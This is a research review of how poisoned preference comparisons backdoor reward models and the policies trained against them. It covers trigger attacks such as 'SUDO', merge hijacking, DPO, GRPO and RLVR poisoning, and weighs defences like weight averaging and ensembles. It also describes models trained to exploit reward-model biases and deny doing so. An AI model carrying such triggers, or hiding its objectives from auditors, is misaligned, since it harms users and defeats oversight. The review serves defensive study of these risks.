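If one training run in five learns an accidental detail that helps it memorize a wrong label, averaging the models' scores keeps 20% of the detail's influence. Averaging their weights keeps only 4% if the networks have two layers. With L layers, weight averaging keeps p^L of a feature's influence, where p is the fraction of runs that learn it, so rare features fade faster in deeper networks. A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full influence under either method.

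Random labeling errors share no pattern, so different runs memorize them in different ways. A trigger appears in every poisoned comparison and always predicts the label, so every run tends to learn it. Rando and Tramèr's attack worked in two sizes of model and with seven different strings, which suggests that nearly every run will learn the trigger once enough comparisons are poisoned. Swapping 25% of the labels at random could therefore do less lasting damage than swapping only the 1% whose comparisons contain "SUDO".

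Ramé and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, expecting that if each reward model relies on the length of a summary, the averaged model probably will too. A planted trigger would presumably behave the same way, but they didn't test one. A backdoor trained with few poisoned comparisons could be an exception. With 212 of them, Rando and Tramèr's model reversed only some of its rankings. If different training runs reversed different rankings, averaging might remove part of the effect.

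Averaging is more promising when only some of the models saw the poison. If one of two models is poisoned, half of them contain the trigger, so p is ½ and the trigger's influence falls to a quarter. A bonus of 4.9 would shrink to about 1.2, or to about 0.2 if one model in five were poisoned. Ramé and colleagues suggest combining reward models trained on data from different groups of labelers, though for other reasons. This could also protect against a dishonest annotator, provided all of that annotator's comparisons go to the same model.

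An attacker who expects merging can make the backdoor stronger beforehand. In the simplest linear case, averaging a model that gives the trigger a bonus of 9.8 with one that gives it no bonus still leaves a bonus of 4.9. *Merge Hijacking*, by Yuan, Xu and colleagues, describes an attack designed for merging. The attacker publishes a language model, and when a user merges it with others, the merged model inherits the backdoor and still performs its ordinary tasks. Merging a clean model with a downloaded one could therefore introduce a backdoor rather than remove one.

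*From Parameters to Feature Space* reports that existing defenses for merged models, which add or subtract sets of weight changes, often can't remove a backdoor without substantially harming ordinary performance. The paper proposes a correction that also uses the network's internal features. The paper isn't about reward models, but a reward model usually starts as a language model and may inherit the same weakness.

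### Scoring with several models

An ensemble keeps its models separate and combines their scores. This takes more computation than merging the models, because each one has to score every response, but the models don't need to have been trained from the same starting weights.

Suppose five reward models score a response 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8, and a response-side trigger adds 5 to a poisoned model's score. In the third column of the table, only the fourth model is poisoned. In the last column, all five were trained on the same poisoned comparisons.

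| How the owner combines the scores | No trigger | Trigger, one model poisoned | Trigger, all five poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.99 | −0.11 | 5.99 |

When one of the five models is poisoned, the mean rises by 1 and the minimum doesn't rise. If the poisoned model had given the lowest score, the minimum would have risen slightly, to the lowest of the other four. The last method penalizes disagreement, so here the trigger lowers the response's score. When all five models are poisoned, they still agree, and the score rises by 5 under every method.

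A prompt-side trigger can also lower the score of a good response, so a single poisoned model can reverse the ranking if the owner uses the ensemble's minimum score. Suppose clean models score two responses at their true qualities, 3 and 1. In the earlier toy example, the trigger changed the weight on quality from 1 to −1.5, so a poisoned model scores them −4.5 and −1.5. With one such model among five, the mean scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the better response still wins, but the minimum scores are −4.5 and −1.5, so the worse response wins.

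Whether the minimum reverses the ranking depends on each model's overall score level, which training doesn't control because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores any constant added to all of a model's scores. If the poisoned model scored everything 10 points higher, its scores would be 5.5 and 8.5, and the minimums would be 3 and 1, which is the correct order. An owner who wants to use the minimum should first put the models on a common scale, though even that might not prevent the reversal. The median ranks the responses correctly in both cases.

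The early studies of reward-model ensembles looked at overoptimization, or reward hacking. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) simulated human feedback with a much larger "gold" reward model. Methods such as using the lowest score in the ensemble or penalizing disagreement between its models reduced overoptimization, even with 25% random label noise. These methods help when a flaw makes the models disagree.

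Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but can't eliminate it when the models share errors. Ensembles worked better when the models came from separate pretraining runs with different random seeds. But different pretraining seeds offer no obvious protection against poisoned comparisons, because every model would still learn the trigger from the same labels.

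An ensemble protects against a trigger only if its models are trained on different comparisons, and splitting the data at random may not be enough. Suppose an owner splits 42,500 comparisons, 212 of them poisoned, among five models. A random split gives each model about 42 poisoned comparisons, which is still 0.5% of its data. If learning the backdoor depends on the percentage, all five models learn it, but if it depends on the absolute number, 42 may be too few. Splitting by annotator would put all 212 in one model's data, making up about 2.5% of it, and leave the other four models clean. This works only if the attacker doesn't control several annotator accounts.

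Splitting the data may also make each model less accurate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of collecting preferences and training, and found that pooling the data from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Some overoptimization still remained after four rounds. Pooling also helps an attacker, since comparisons poisoned in the first round would be used to train every later reward model.

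### An ensemble that isolates the trigger

Some newer ensembles do target planted triggers, but in text classifiers. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains the main classifier alongside a deliberately weak one, which might be only the first few layers of the network. A trigger is an easy shortcut, so the weak model learns it quickly. Training multiplies the two models' predicted probabilities, a method called a product of experts. The main model then gets less training signal to learn whatever the weak one already predicts.

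Suppose the main model gives a poisoned example's false label a probability of 10%, and the weak model gives it 95%. With equal weight on both, the combined odds are (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.1, which is a probability of 68%. The error that drives the main model toward the false label falls from 0.90 to 0.32. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2024) extends the method to several kinds of trigger at once by using several weak models and another network that sets the weight of each.

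The method might transfer to a response-side trigger, since a bonus for one word is as easy a shortcut for a reward model as for a classifier. A prompt-side trigger is harder because a weak model may be unable to learn the reversal if it can't judge response quality, which would leave the main model to learn it. The weak model might also absorb legitimate signals, such as politeness, and make the reward model less accurate.

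The table sets out what each repair assumes and where the evidence stops.

| Repair | Assumption | Result | Untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean data | Ordinary examples change the weights that the backdoor uses | Judge (Tong and colleagues): top scores fell from 93.8% to 6.25%, but the average score stayed well above normal | A reward model with a trigger that never occurs in the clean data |
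| Further training with the trigger and correct labels | The owner knows the trigger | Image classifiers (*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*): described as the optimal defense | A reward model with a prompt-side trigger |
| Weight averaging | The models don't share the backdoor, or store it in different weights | Judges (Tong and colleagues): top scores fell to 0%, but the pairwise win rate only to 58.8%. Reward models (Ramé and colleagues): less memorization of random label errors | Several reward models trained on the same poisoned comparisons |
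| Combining scores | Most of the models are clean | Reward models (Eisenstein and colleagues): reward hacking decreased, but shared errors remained | A planted trigger, with the data split at random or by annotator |
| Training alongside a weak model | The trigger is easier to learn than the real task | Text classifiers (*From Shortcuts to Triggers*): the weak model captures the trigger | A reward model, especially one with a prompt-side trigger |

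## Does the backdoor pass to a policy trained against the reward model?

A policy can acquire the backdoor from a poisoned reward model, but in the best-known experiments this took more poison than corrupting the reward model itself. Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model by poisoning 0.5% of its comparisons, while their policies acquired the backdoor only at about 5%. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from responses it has written itself. A poisoned reward model may give harmful answers a high score after the trigger "SUDO", but this doesn't affect the policy until it receives a prompt containing "SUDO" and writes a harmful answer.

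### What has to happen during training

A policy can learn a backdoor with a prompt-side trigger only if some of its training prompts contain the trigger. The policy must also sometimes produce the behavior that the reward model favors, and the higher score must outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a response-side trigger, the policy has to write the trigger itself.

The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes response y, π(y) the probability that the trained policy does, and r(y) the response's score. Training maximizes

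Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, so r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ).

If one kind of response scores Δ higher than the rest, perfect training multiplies its odds by e^(Δ/β). A bonus shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out, as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss.

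Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests and refuses the rest, refusals are two points better in quality, and β is 0.5. Without the trigger, training lowers the harmful share to 0.1%. In the earlier toy model, a trigger in the prompt changed the weight on quality from 1 to −1.5. With that trigger, harmful answers score three points higher than refusals, and training raises their share to 95.5%.

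Real training approaches this solution in small steps and may stop far short of it. If p is the current probability of a harmful answer, the average score is p × Δ plus a constant, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of p is

p (1 − p) × Δ.

This slope is the average push toward harmful answers, before the penalty. With a three-point advantage, it is 0.14 when p is 5% and 0.48 when p is 20%. The behavior becomes easier to reinforce as it becomes more common, so a policy may barely change for a long time and then change quickly.

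### Rando and Tramèr's policies

Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters against poisoned reward models with 7 billion parameters. They ran the policies on 224 random test prompts, each with and without "SUDO" at the end. A clean reward model scored how harmless the answers were. The researchers removed "SUDO" before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers.

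With clean data, PPO made both models much more harmless, and adding "SUDO" had no effect. The backdoor appeared in both model sizes at a poisoning rate of 5% and was stronger at 10%. It worked on subjects that the poisoned prompts hadn't covered, so Rando and Tramèr call it universal.

One test prompt is a question about whether to run over a person standing in front of the car who won't move. At 4% poisoning, both policies refused or dismissed the question, with or without "SUDO". At 5%, the larger policy answered yes when the trigger was present, while the smaller one told a rambling story about a truck driver and never answered. At 10%, the smaller policy wrote "Run them over!"

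Without the trigger, both 10% policies answered the same question with three dots, and did the same when a self-described reporter asked for help framing a mayor for murder. Rando and Tramèr report that the policies stayed harmless on ordinary prompts. These answers were harmless, but an owner who read a few of them would know that something was wrong. The unpoisoned policies weren't good assistants either, and answered the question about the car with "Sorry, what?" Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training often produced poor text. They reduced the problem by adjusting the drift penalty and training the reward model to reject garbled answers.

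The backdoor also worked with 3% poison when they trained the policy for two passes over the prompts instead of one, though it was weaker than with 5% and a single pass. When they instead poisoned only conversations about murder, still at 3%, the policy gave harmful answers to triggered prompts about murder, but the effect carried over only partly to other harmful topics. Training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness made no difference.

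The murder experiment helps show where the generalization happens. As described earlier, a reward model poisoned on a single topic at 3% reversed its rankings on harmful prompts in general. The policy evidently didn't learn everything such a reward model would reward. "SUDO" appeared only in its training prompts about murder, so the policy couldn't earn a reward for harmful answers on other topics.

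Rando and Tramèr also fine-tuned models on the poisoned data without any reinforcement learning. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor didn't extend to new prompts and topics, so they conclude that reinforcement learning makes it universal. That conclusion may hold only for their data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, supervised fine-tuning with about 90 poisoned examples made models comply with over 90% of new harmful requests that contained the trigger. Those examples replaced an explicit refusal with a detailed harmful answer, whereas Rando and Tramèr's replaced the annotator's preferred reply with the rejected one, which is often a much smaller change. The newer study also took its test requests from the same collection as its poisoned examples, so the backdoor may have generalized to them more easily.

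### Why the policy needs more poison

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, a higher poisoning rate strengthens the reversal in the reward model and puts more triggered prompts into the policy's training. Both effects help the attacker, and the experiments did not vary them separately.

In the invented example above, if the policy answers every prompt once and gives harmful answers 5% of the time, 212 triggered prompts produce about 11 harmful answers to reinforce, while 2,130 produce about 107. The reward model trained on only 212 poisoned comparisons also tends to prefer the harmful answer by a smaller margin. If the margin were 0.5 points instead of 3, even perfect training would raise the harmful share only from 5% to 12.5%.

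The reward model's accuracy doesn't explain why the backdoor appeared in the policy at 5% poisoning but not at 4%. With the trigger present, the 7B reward model was almost as inaccurate at 4% as at 5%, and the number of triggered prompts grew by only a quarter. The threshold could come from a policy that changes slowly at first and then quickly, or from ordinary variation between training runs. The main comparison has only one run for each policy size and poisoning rate, so 5% is best read as a rough threshold for this setup.

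Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate mislabeled comparisons, and this tolerance might also protect it against poisoned ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward model learned from the same noisy labels and still learned the trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

### When the policy never sees the trigger

All of these results assume that developers reuse the prompts from the comparisons when they train the policy. Rando and Tramèr took this assumption from a procedure published by Anthropic researchers. If a developer trains the policy on a separate set of prompts, the policy may never see "SUDO". The reward model would still contain the backdoor, but the policy would have no chance to learn it. Neither a dishonest annotator nor someone who only publishes a reward model can do much about this.

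Two other features of the experiment affect how realistic it is. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels, which favors the attacker. They used replies that other models had written years earlier, which may work against the attacker, because a real annotator would see replies from the developer's own model and could choose prompts that tend to make it misbehave.

*BadGPT* assumes that the victim uses both a reward model and reinforcement learning code from the attacker, who can therefore insert the trigger into the policy's training prompts. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 as the policy, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, and DistilBERT, a small network, as the reward model. They used "cf" as the trigger and poisoned 10% of the reward model's data.

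| | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 92.72% | 92.47% | 97.23% |
| Policy | 93.76% | 92.64% | 98.37% |

In one example, a reviewer calls a film idiotic. The policy outputs "negative" when asked for the emotion of the text and "positive" when asked for the "cf emotion".

The backdoor was no less effective in the policy than in the reward model. But the task was about as easy as it could be. In the published examples, the policy answers with one of two words, so it would have produced the rewarded one almost immediately. A detailed answer to a dangerous request is much harder to find by trial and error. Shi and colleagues also give no attack success rate for an unpoisoned policy. Judging by its accuracy, an unpoisoned policy would probably mislabel about 6% of reviews, so the backdoor must account for most of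 the 98.37% attack success rate.

### A word the policy almost never writes

With a response-side trigger, reusing the prompts doesn't help, because the trigger has to appear in the policy's own writing. Suppose the starting model includes a certain rare string in one response per million, and the reward model gives that string a bonus of 4.94, the value from the earlier toy example. The formula for the trained policy gives these results:

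| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | about 20,000 | 2% |
| 0.25 | about 380 million | 99.7% |

Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 makes the trigger go from rare to nearly certain in the trained policy's output. A policy that always writes a one-in-a-million string has a drift of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the penalty is β times that amount. The penalty exceeds the bonus at β = 0.5, where it is 6.9 points, but falls below it at β = 0.25, where it is 3.5 points. The two are equal at a β of about 0.36. Values of β from different studies can't be compared directly because reward models use different scales, but a weaker penalty always favors the trigger.

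All of this describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. In 100,000 responses, the string would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once. The policy would have to write about three million responses to raise that chance to 95%. The average push toward the string is p (1 − p) × Δ, or about 0.000005, which is some 29,000 times weaker than the push toward harmful answers in the earlier example.

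*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) ran into this obstacle in a defensive experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored language model to guess its own trigger, with a higher reward for better guesses. Early in training, the model almost never produced a guess that earned much reward, and when it did, the update was too weak to make similar guesses more likely. The paper solved the problem by saving successful guesses and substituting them for 10% of the model's new responses in each training step. An attacker who controls only the comparisons can't replace the policy's responses this way.

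A response-side trigger is much more likely to reach the policy if the policy already writes it. The judge in an earlier section that accepted "Thought process:" ruined a policy because the policy evidently wrote that phrase on its own. The attack in *RLHFPoison* rewards long answers to "How" questions, which a policy can also find on its own because some of its answers are always longer than others. An attacker has to choose between a string too rare for anyone to find by accident and one common enough for the policy to find.

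### Teaching the policy the behavior first

Poisoned comparisons can also help the policy produce the rewarded behavior. Many developers fine-tune the starting model on the preferred replies from the same dataset that trains the reward model. If the attacker's replies are among them, the policy learns the behavior before reinforcement learning begins.

Baumgärtner and colleagues studied this route in *Best-of-Venom*. Their attack has no secret trigger and aims to produce positive or negative mentions of a chosen name. A typical planted reply gives ordinary advice about wrinkles and then compares it to Coca Cola preventing thirst. They poisoned Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and a larger dataset of questions and answers from Reddit.

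| | Anthropic | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned comparisons | 2,000 (4.6%) | 3,500 (1%) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | 1,000 (2.3%) | 2,000 (5.1%) |

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, and the reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version. The researchers used best-of-N training, which fine-tunes the policy on the top-scoring responses and is simpler than PPO. They sampled 32 responses per prompt and ran three rounds. If a behavior has a 3% chance of appearing in any one response, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 32 will show it, so the reward model often has such a response to select. For the one-in-a-million string above, the chance is 0.003%.

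The researchers tested all 24 combinations of six names, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if mentions of the name with the intended sentiment became more frequent over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked replies at the end. Eighteen attacks succeeded. In nine of these, all positive, over 95% of replies at the end mentioned the name with the intended sentiment. Negative mentions were harder to produce and accounted for five of the six failures.

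The table gives some of the results. Its second column shows how often the poisoned reward model scored a planted reply higher than the one people had preferred.

| Target and dataset | Reward model prefers planted reply | Wanted mentions before best-of-N | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugees, positive, Anthropic | 95.4% | 3.1% | 99.7% |
| Coca Cola, positive, Anthropic | 97.0% | 7.9% | 99.9% |
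| Coca Cola, negative, Anthropic | 71.4% | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Coca Cola, positive, Reddit | 94.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Shell, negative, Reddit | 91.6% | 5.3% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned policy already made the mention the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a policy that mentions the name at least that often. But six of the 18 successful attacks started below that rate, so their results don't support a firm minimum. They also suggest that the reward model has to prefer the planted replies at least 82.8% of the time, though the negative attack on Coca Cola was an exception.

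Neither number explains the difference between the first and fourth rows. The two attacks started from nearly the same frequency, and their reward models preferred the planted replies about equally often, but one attack took over the policy and the other barely affected it. One possible reason is that the second column overstates the backdoor's strength on Reddit. A clean reward model preferred the positive planted replies 62% of the time on average on Reddit, compared with 31% on Anthropic's data, perhaps because a language model had written them. A general preference for that style gives the name no advantage when the policy's own responses are compared with one another.

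Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned policies' responses. Early in training, it rarely chose responses with the mention the attacker wanted, although some were available. It chose them often only after most of the responses contained the mention. They therefore recommend taking the fine-tuning data and the comparisons from different sources. They didn't train a policy on the clean reward model's choices, so the result is indirect evidence that this defense would work.

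*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* comes closer to a direct test and uses a real trigger, the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games." The researchers poisoned the refusal examples in the policy's fine-tuning data, the reward model's comparisons, or both. They then trained the policy with PPO, reusing the poisoned prompts.

Poisoning only the fine-tuning data failed, because PPO with a clean reward model removed the backdoor almost completely. Poisoning only the comparisons, at a rate of 5%, also failed. When the researchers poisoned both, the backdoor survived in Llama-3 8B and the larger Qwen3 models. It did not survive in Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. For Llama-3, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make a clear difference with a poisoned reward model.

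This fits the requirements for transfer. The fine-tuning examples make the policy write harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model keeps rewarding them. Without the examples, the policy rarely writes such answers, so the reward model has few to reinforce.

This result is harder to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr, who say their attack works even with clean fine-tuning data but give no figures for that case. Differences between the starting models may explain the disagreement. The fine-tuning data in the newer study included 4,500 refusals, almost a fifth of the total, which probably made harmful answers much rarer at the start of PPO.

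The reward model alone may also have failed because the poisoned data was weak. The researchers chose comparisons at random and swapped the labels, but the rejected reply in Anthropic's data isn't always harmful. One of their examples is a question about ambushing Joe Biden. After the swap, the favored reply says only that this is a very serious question, while the other asks how it could be done. Training on that comparison does little to make a reward model favor harmful answers.

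An extra training stage can also interrupt the attack. When the researchers added a round of clean direct preference optimization between fine-tuning and PPO, it suppressed the backdoor from fine-tuning so thoroughly that PPO with the poisoned reward model could no longer restore it. When they poisoned that round instead, the backdoor persisted through PPO.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same solution as the formula above, but it trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy doesn't have to generate a harmful answer by chance, because the poisoned comparison contains one and marks it as preferred. This should make DPO easier to poison.

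*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to backdoor a model trained with DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. The paper takes the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who put it at 5%. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the 0.5% applies only to carefully chosen comparisons. The attacker trains a clean DPO policy on the whole dataset, then poisons the comparisons where that policy most strongly favors the harmless reply. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful a backdoored Llama-2 7B's answers were after five passes over the data.

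| Poisoning rate | Random comparisons | Chosen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, when they were deliberately chosen, was about as effective as poisoning 4% at random. Rando and Tramèr used random selection for their main result, and with that method DPO needed 4% to 5%, almost the same as PPO. The DPO models also trained for up to five passes over the data, while most of the PPO policies trained for one.

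A dishonest annotator would struggle to use this method, since it requires access to everyone's comparisons and a model similar to the victim's. The best comparisons for Llama-2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Rando and Tramèr tried a similar selection rule on their reward models and found little benefit. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two separate learning stages make it harder to attack efficiently.

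The *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments give better evidence that DPO is more vulnerable, because they used random selection and the same trigger for both methods. With clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 92.8% of triggered requests after DPO, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. PPO produced almost no harmful answers, even with 5% of the reward model's training comparisons poisoned. The settings still differed, since DPO updated all of the network's weights while PPO trained only a small add-on, and β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. A lower β makes DPO easier to poison, as Pathmanathan and colleagues found and as the formula predicts.

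DPO doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* often failed to act on the preferences they had learned.

### Newer training methods and larger models

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, and training compares each response's score with the rest of its group:

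advantage = (score − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

GRPO makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preferences, on the assumption that a fixed rule, such as checking a mathematical answer, provides the scores. The protection comes from that rule, and nothing in the GRPO formula would remove a backdoor from scores provided by a reward model, the setup that *Hail to the Thief* (2025) describes.

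GRPO might even make a weak backdoor more effective. Suppose one response in a group of eight contains a response-side trigger that earns a small bonus, and the other seven have equal scores. The triggered response's advantage is √7, or about 2.6, however small the bonus is, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is proportional to the bonus. In practice the other responses also differ in quality, so a tiny bonus would still have little effect compared with those differences. GRPO also doesn't help a rare string appear in the first place. A string that appears in one in a million responses would turn up in about one in 125,000 groups of eight.

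In *bi-GRPO*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-2 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on harmful prompts, each shown with and without a trigger, and rewarded harmful answers only when the trigger was present. The models then gave harmful answers to 99% to 100% of triggered test prompts. Reinforcement learning can therefore install a backdoor efficiently when the attacker runs the training, the policy sees the trigger constantly, and the reward is exactly what the attacker wants. Because Ji and colleagues wrote the reward rule themselves and removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, the experiment doesn't show that a backdoor passes from a poisoned reward model to the policy.

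A limited search found no test of GRPO with a reward model backdoored through poisoned comparisons. Among the studies here, Rando and Tramèr trained the largest policy against such a reward model, with 13 billion parameters. They found no difference between 7 and 13 billion, but the failure with Qwen3 1.7B suggests that a policy can be too small to learn the backdoor.

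## Can poisoned rewards give a policy a hidden conditional objective?

Poisoned rewards may be able to give a policy a hidden conditional objective, but a limited search found no experiment that shows this. Such an objective is a goal that the policy pursues only under a certain condition and that ordinary testing does not reveal. Researchers have used rewards to make policies give harmful answers after a trigger, but a policy can obey a trigger without having a goal. They have also found that rewarding one kind of bad behavior can produce other, unrewarded kinds, but those experiments had no secret trigger.

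### How to tell a habit from a goal

Suppose a reward model favors answers that mention Coca Cola when the prompt contains "SUDO", and a policy learns from its scores. The policy may learn a conditional response, such as mentioning Coca Cola after the trigger, or a conditional objective, such as selling more Coca Cola after the trigger. Its answers to the training prompts could look the same in both cases.

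The two policies would behave differently in new situations. If a user asked for help filling an online shopping basket, a policy with the goal would add Coca Cola, even though training never rewarded it for buying anything. If the user said that brand names put them off, that policy would stop mentioning Coca Cola and perhaps criticize the other drinks, while a policy with only the habit would keep mentioning it.

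The strongest evidence that a policy has a goal is that it finds new ways to reach the same end, especially when its usual behavior would no longer work. Transfer to unseen tasks is weaker evidence because a broad habit can also transfer. For example, a policy that has learned to obey every request after "SUDO" will obey requests on new topics without having a goal. Reasoning that refers to the goal is also evidence, unless the policy learned to write it from examples. It proves little if the reasoning never mentions a goal, because models can leave out what influenced them. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale et al., 2026) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time.

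A tester also has to repeat each test without the trigger because, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism*, a model may have learned to produce the planted behavior all the time. They also found that narrow training can damage a model. In one set of 80 models with planted decision rules, chat quality fell to about 86% of the original model's. Strange behavior after a trigger may therefore come from damage rather than a hidden objective.

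*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) includes a toy case that comes close to a conditional goal. An agent crosses a grid and sees only the squares around it. The grid has holes in random places, so the agent has to find a new route each time. It normally heads for the user's destination at the top right, but after a trigger appears, it heads for the attacker's destination at the top left. However, the rule "go north-west and avoid holes" would produce similar routes, so a tester would have to move the attacker's destination to find out whether the agent is seeking it.

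### Harmful answers from a correct grader

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a rule or program grades the response, such as by comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known solution. RLVR has no reward model to poison, but Guo, Shi and colleagues (*Backdoors in RLVR*, 2026) planted a backdoor by poisoning only the prompts.

Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable problem, a harmful request, and a long trigger text that tied the two tasks together. If the policy complied with the harmful request, it also solved the problem and could earn a reward, but if it refused, it stopped before solving the problem and received a negative reward. Compliance therefore earned higher rewards than refusal, even though the grader looked only at the problem and graded it correctly.

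The researchers trained five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science or programming. They added 200 poisoned examples each time and describe this as less than 2% of the data, but their dataset sizes give about 2.4% for mathematics, 1.5% for science and 2.0% for programming. The attack worked about equally well in larger datasets with the same number of poisoned examples, which matches the experiments on language models described earlier.

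Guo and colleagues report that the trigger reduced safety performance by 73% on average, and elsewhere they give 73% as the increase in harmful responses. The effect appears smaller in their main table. Averaged over all models and tasks, the backdoored policies gave a harmful answer to 69% of triggered requests, compared with 14% for the original models, a difference of 55 percentage points.

The trigger text itself accounts for part of that difference. The table's baseline for Qwen2.5-7B, 13.9%, matches that model's average on three sets of harmful requests without the trigger. With the trigger, the unpoisoned model averaged 23% and the backdoored model 65%, so the backdoor accounts for about 42 points in this model.

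A request also counted as a success if any of eight sampled answers was harmful. If all requests were equally likely to produce a harmful answer, a 69% success rate would require only 14% of individual answers to be harmful. The backdoor was still well hidden, since without the trigger, the poisoned policies' safety scores were within 0.6 points of those of policies trained on the same data without poison.

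The backdoor also worked on kinds of unsafe behavior that were not in the poisoned data, including harmful tasks for agents that use tools and requests for malicious code. On these tests, the attack success rate was 81.9% for a backdoored Qwen2.5-3B and 21.7% for the original model. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of poisoned examples reached 38.9%, although it did better on the kind of request in the poisoned data, with 78.8% compared to 68.9%.

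Guo and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning makes a model memorize particular answers, while rewards amplify many kinds of harmful behavior that the model already produces occasionally. That may be right, but the two backdoors also had different triggers. The supervised backdoor used a single made-up word, while the reward-based one used long instructions that make even a clean model less safe. Some of the reward-based backdoor's better transfer may come from those instructions.

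All these results can be explained by a simple rule of complying with the request when the trigger is present. The user chooses the harmful end each time, and the policy only has to carry out the request. A policy with a harmful goal of its own would also do harm when the user had asked for something innocent, or look for another way when the obvious one was blocked. The experiments don't test for either behavior. Guo and colleagues describe their method as restricted to unlocking harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor has the same limitation, because it also answers whatever the user requests.

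### A model trained to please reward models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the clearest attempt to give a language model a hidden goal, though it didn't use a secret trigger. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and another was that they give higher scores to answers in Spanish that contain a color word. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and to deny doing so.

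The researchers left other biases, including the one about color words, out of this later training. The model exploited held-out biases too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This can be explained by a general goal of pleasing reward models, but not by a separate habit for each trained bias.

The held-out biases are strong but not conclusive evidence of a goal, because a model can learn a behavior just from reading about it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden behaviors by training them on 40,000 documents about a fictional model that behaved that way. The documents about reward models might have directly taught some of the held-out behaviors in the same way.

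In this experiment, nobody planted a secret trigger in a reward model. The model's behaviors depend on the situation (for example, chocolate matters only in recipes), but its goal of pleasing reward models is always active. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a model can have a hidden objective, but not that a poisoned reward model can create one.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioral tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could use the model only through its ordinary interface, without access to the weights or the training data.

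Other researchers have since studied an open copy of the model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. *Diff Mining* compared the copy's word predictions with those of the model before the special training, and found words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish text, it also found names of colors, a trace of the held-out bias. This shows that the model had learned about the bias, but not that exploiting it had become one of the model's objectives.

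Dietz and colleagues came closer to identifying the model's reasons by training a small add-on that switches on after the model has answered and reviews the answer honestly. The add-on flagged 96.6% of answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model that read the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the biased ones. In one review, the add-on wrote that the answer included a country's population because the reward model favors such details.

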